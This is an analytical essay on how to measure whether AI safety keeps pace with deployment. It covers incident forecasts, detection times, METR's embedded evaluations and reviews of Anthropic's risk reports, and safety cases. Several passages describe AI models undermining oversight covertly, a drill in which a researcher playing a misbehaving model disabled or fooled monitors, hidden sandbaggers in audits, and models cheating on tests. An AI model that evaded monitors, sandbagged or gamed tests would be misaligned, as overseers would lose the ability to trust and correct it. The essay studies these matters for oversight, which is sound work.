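Before each release, a developer could publish how many serious incidents it expects, and later publish how many occurred. Suppose it forecasts four incidents in the first ten million tasks, and ten occur. If the forecast had been right, there would have been less than a 1% chance of ten or more, so the developer probably misjudged either the model or how people would use it. Comparing forecasts with outcomes checks the whole method of assessment, including whether the tests resembled real use.

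A developer could manipulate both the forecast and the count of incidents, by forecasting a high number such as 50 to be safe or by looking less hard for incidents after release. Outsiders would need to do some of the counting, and any score should penalise forecasts that are too high as well as too low.

Companies mostly describe the risk of misalignment in words, which are hard to check against outcomes. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated it "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic's rating had risen to "low". Short of a catastrophe, it is unclear how many incidents would prove either rating wrong. Cotra argues that the industry's safety claims in general are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Progress would be adequate if companies' numerical forecasts held up over several releases while the total number of serious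 incidents fell.

### Near misses and time to detection

A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but didn't, either because a safeguard worked or by luck. Near misses give earlier warning than disasters, but a count of them has the same bias as any count of reported incidents. Two better measures are how long the developer took to notice each near miss and whether its own monitoring detected the failure before anyone else did.

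The 2026 record is poor on both, with delays ranging from three days at AISI to two months at Anthropic. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse, which it had not noticed at the time.

A short average detection time doesn't rule out dangerous delays in some cases. For example, if a group of agents needs two days to do irreversible damage, and the developer detects such groups after one day on average, about 14% (e^−2) of the groups will go undetected for the full two days, assuming detection is equally likely at every moment. To reduce that share to 1%, the developer would have to cut the average to about ten hours.

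These figures also exclude unnoticed incidents. Drills avoid this problem because the people who stage a fake attack know when it started. In a similar exercise described in METR's June 2026 progress report, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have detected the plan almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

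That reassurance may not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can see much that the public can't. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving such evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps across the industry.

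Their access has already revealed a difference between public and private claims. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a threshold.

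METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

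In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no. He argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. He also doesn't consider it independent, since METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR's willingness to publish harsh findings partly addresses the doubt about its independence, but not the one about its authority.

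Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Rival companies could then copy the methods that work, scientists outside the industry could form their own views, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators were any good. Evaluators' findings would be adequate evidence of safety if outsiders could check them and the company being evaluated could not end the arrangement after a bad report.

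### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On October 20, 2026, three METR researchers published the clearest outside verdict on a company's safety argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It assesses the claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low.

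Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that conclusion on eight claims. The most important is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Several others depend on it. For example, staff have seen no severe misalignment, which is evidence that there is none if models can't misbehave secretly. Anthropic also argues that if a model tried something catastrophic, the company would probably detect and stop it.

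METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If those methods would produce a "low" rating even when the risk was higher, the rating is weak evidence that the risk is low. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

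The review was fairly lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the access Anthropic has since promised embedded evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during publication.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic partly because of limited model capability. METR's main disagreement in its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because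 other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in question.

### Would the argument survive a more capable model?

METR's reasoning suggests a simple test for any claim that a model is safe. A catastrophe from misalignment requires three things, so its chance is roughly:

risk = chance of dangerous aims × chance that safeguards fail × chance that the model is capable enough

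In a hypothetical example, a developer's model has a 20% chance of having dangerous aims. If it does, its safeguards have a 50% chance of failing, and if they fail, the model has a 1% chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying these chances gives a risk of 0.1%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and the other chances stay the same, the risk rises to 5%.

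A second developer might also have a risk of 0.1%, but with a 2% chance of dangerous aims, a 5% chance that safeguards fail, and a 100% chance that the model is capable enough. Both developers could truthfully report the same low risk today. Recalculating with the chance of sufficient capability set to 100% for both shows the difference, because the first developer's risk rises to 10% while the second's stays at 0.1%.

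Nobody can measure these chances precisely, but the test can still be applied to each step of an argument. For example, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, so monitors would catch at least one. If monitors catch 30% of attempts, they have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts. But a more capable model might need only one attempt, which the monitors would have a 30% chance of catching. METR's exercise inside Anthropic has a similar weakness, because its results are reassuring only about models that have to write their plans down. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

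A model that can't do harm is safe for now, so limited capability is a fair reason to allow its use, but it isn't evidence that safety is keeping up. This reason may not hold for long, so the developer should state in advance which new ability would invalidate it.

### Safety cases and their critics

A safety case breaks the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The shop could make a short safety case for the claim that its agent can't lose more than $200,000 in a day. The payment software refuses any refund above $50 and stops after 4,000 refunds, and a programmer has checked both rules. This argument would still hold if the agent were far more capable, as long as it couldn't alter the payment software.

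Pan and colleagues recommend a similar document, which they call a "reliability case". Anthropic's eight claims form a much more ambitious argument, and most of its steps depend on judgement.

Some people want to use safety cases to control the pace of AI. A company would have to convince outside auditors that a model was safe before deploying it, and halt development if it could not. Westover (2026) makes two main objections to this plan in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project.

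Blocking dangerous deployments would be insufficient even if auditors never made a mistake. A spy could steal a company's methods, or the model itself, before the company deployed anything. Auditors might also call a halt too late for a company to stop safely or for governments to reach an agreement. This plan could also make companies less willing to release models or run risky tests, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

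His second objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements, under great pressure to let development continue. Westover expects this to lead to safetywashing, where companies carry on dangerously but with a stamp of approval. He also worries that auditors might favour some companies, or might stop development for so long that an adversary catches up.

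The first objection is strong against a system that relies on safety cases alone, but few people need to defend such a system. Amodei's proposed law, though not a reply to Westover, combines risk assessments with audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of development. A safety case could also cover internal use and security against theft, and auditors could require one before training begins.

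One reply to the second objection is that the burden of proof should fall on the company. If nobody can make a convincing case, the auditors should refuse, and the system would be working as intended. Westover doubts they would refuse, and METR's review gives some support to each side. METR said publicly that the argument was far from adequate, but it also agreed with the conclusion and had no power to stop anything. The law might not provide that power either. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic's draft bill would make it extremely hard for the US government to block a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

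The best argument for keeping safety cases is that Westover's alternatives don't remove the need for them. He would start with blunt rules, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research. Such a rule is easy to check, but it doesn't indicate when lifting it would be safe. Westover accepts this, and wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime. He argues persuasively against relying on safety cases to set the pace today. For now, they are more useful as a measure of progress, because comparing successive cases would show whether developers were depending less on their models' limitations.

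### Current readings and adequate ones

No regulator has adopted the targets below. They follow from the arithmetic above and from a judgement about how much doubt is tolerable.

| Measure | Current reading | Reading that would show safety gaining on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on private, changing tests | Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 71% less often than Opus 5, with a plausible range of 45% to 91% | A fall of more than 78% a year on fresh questions if use grows 4.6-fold, or 89% if severity also doubles |
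| Blind audits | Auditors caught all three overt saboteurs, but only one of two well-hidden sandbaggers, and wrongly flagged three harmless models | About 30 well-hidden aims caught in a row, with few false alarms among as many harmless models |
| Forecast and observed incidents | Anthropic rates the risk of misalignment in words, as "low" | Numerical forecasts that hold for several releases, while total serious incidents fall |
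| Time to detection | Three days at AISI, eight days at OpenAI, two months at Anthropic | In surprise drills, the developer's own monitors catch 99% of attacks before the damage is irreversible |
| Embedded outside evaluators | METR agrees that risk is low, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence on research acceleration | Evidence that outsiders can check, from evaluators whom the company can't dismiss |
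| Safety argument for a more capable model | METR's agreement rests mainly on limited capability | The argument still holds if the model is assumed capable of causing a catastrophe |
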